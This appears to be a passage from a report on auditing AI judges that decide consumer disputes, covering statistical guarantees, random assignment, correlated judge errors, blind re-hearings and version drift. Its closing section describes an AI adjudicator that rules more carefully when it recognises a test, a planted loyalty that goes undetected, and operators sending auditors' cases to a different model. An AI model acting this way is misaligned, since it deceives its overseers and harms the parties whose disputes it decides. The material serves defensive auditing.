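With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an alteration drawn at random from the kinds tested has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than 0.5. Across four judges of chatbot answers, the correlation between the adjusted scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%.

The guarantee covers measured biases, and unknown ones only if their effect is no larger. It applies only to that set of cases and those kinds of alteration, and it doesn't mean that any particular score is correct. It is also an average over random alterations, so an adjudicator that favors one company in one case in a thousand could stay within the permitted 1%.

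The method would suit adjudicators poorly, because most of the protection comes from moving the scores closer together. The proof requires τ to exceed Δ√(2/δ), so Δ must be below about 0.035 here. The proof sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the guarantee doesn't come from the noise.

If an adjudicator's sensitivity were ten times too high, the spread of its scores would have to shrink to about a tenth. A 70% refund would become 52% and a 30% refund 48%, which would reduce the bias but also remove most of the difference between strong and weak claims. In win-or-lose rulings, shrinking the spread would not change the outcome, because a score just above the midpoint would stay above it.

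It is better to remove the cue where possible. This can be done by masking names or, as Lukassen and colleagues point out, by averaging the results from both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer shown first.

### Monitoring rulings in use

Win rates are the easiest figures to collect and to misread, because a chain that wins 83% of its cases may have settled the ones it deserved to lose. Similarly, the measure of family favouritism that Awuni and colleagues corrected had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the models being judged.

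Assigning disputes at random allows a fairer comparison between adjudicators. If 20 adjudicators each hear about 1,000 of a chain's disputes in a year and the chain wins 60% overall, chance alone would put at least one of them outside 55% to 65% in only two or three years out of a hundred. An adjudicator that rules for the chain 68% of the time therefore needs an explanation. The comparison can't reveal a bias that all 20 share.

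**Correlation between panel members** shows how much their agreement is worth. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, which would make a five-member panel worth 1.6 or 2.1 votes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would be expected to do this on fewer than one. Measuring these errors requires known answers, so the board should mix some secret test disputes into each panel's ordinary work.

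Auditors can also mislead themselves by counting votes instead of cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), treating every judge's vote as separate evidence produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each case counted once.

In a **blind re-hearing**, another panel that includes some humans decides a random sample of disputes without seeing the parties' names or the original ruling. Repeat measurements in Gujarat checked pollution readings in a similar way.

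The Los Angeles court shows why the sample must be random. Only 6% of defendants in its debt-collection cases respond. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, three trained law students reviewed each of 188 cases that the plaintiffs had won by default. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

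If a new panel re-heard 2% of a hotel chain's 20,000 annual disputes, it would issue 400 rulings a year. If it changed 40 of the original outcomes, and 30 of those changes went against the chain, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.002. The new panel could be the biased one, so experts should examine the changed cases before anyone blames the original adjudicator.

**Drift after an update** can change how an adjudicator decides cases without favouring one side. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of AI judges on the same research proposals. A new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one, and a new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific reasons for each. An adjudicator that refunded exactly half in every dispute would pass every party-swap test, so the auditor must also check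 that it can tell strong claims from weak ones.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test runs before a new version takes over. They would withhold a version that has stopped distinguishing between cases, rescore the cases if their ranking has changed, and adjust the scale if only the average score has moved. Such a small audit can reveal the type of problem but give a wrong estimate of its size. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals, but for 33% of a larger set. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that most upgrades they tested brought no reliable gain in accuracy.

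Pinning the model version should prevent drift during a term, and rerunning 200 stored disputes each month would help catch an operator that broke its promise to keep the version fixed. A change as large as the one between the two Claude versions would alter about 22 of the 200 rulings. If 3% of rulings change when the same version reruns the disputes, about six would change by chance.

Several buyers' organisations could share this testing. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that pooled tests cover a wider range of cases, but that one participant working with the provider can send false figures to make the model look fair. Each organisation should therefore publish its retired test cases and the signed rulings on them, so that others can check the count.

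### What a pass can't rule out

A model may rule more carefully when it recognises a test, as Finke and Casper suspected of the newer models in their study of corporate loyalty. The operator may also recognise a test and send the auditor's cases to a less biased model. After launch, the auditor should submit realistic disputes through ordinary users' accounts. It should also submit paired complaints several weeks apart, because two nearly identical complaints on the same day would reveal the test.

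Rare favours are hard to find even without deception. If 300 swapped pairs produce no changed rulings, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 of the chain's 20,000 disputes. The test would miss a planted loyalty if no case contained its trigger.

Tests of an adjudicator's rulings can't detect influence that nobody has used yet. Suppose a manager at the operator can edit the adjudicator's instructions but has never done so, and every test finds nothing wrong. The chain then asks the manager for one favour, in a dispute that will set the precedent for all vague orders. A random sample of 2% of rulings has a 2% chance of including that one, and even then it may look like an honest mistake.

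An adjudicator with good test results still needs fixed terms, pooled pay and outside appointment, because the results show how one version ruled on past cases and don't limit what anyone can do to influence the next one. The auditor can test these protections directly by having a staff member without permission try to edit the instructions, a large customer send a private message about an open case, and someone ask for a different adjudicator after the draw. The system should refuse and record each attempt. If any attempt succeeds, the adjudicator fails the audit, however fair its rulings have been, because a party could do the same thing during its own case.
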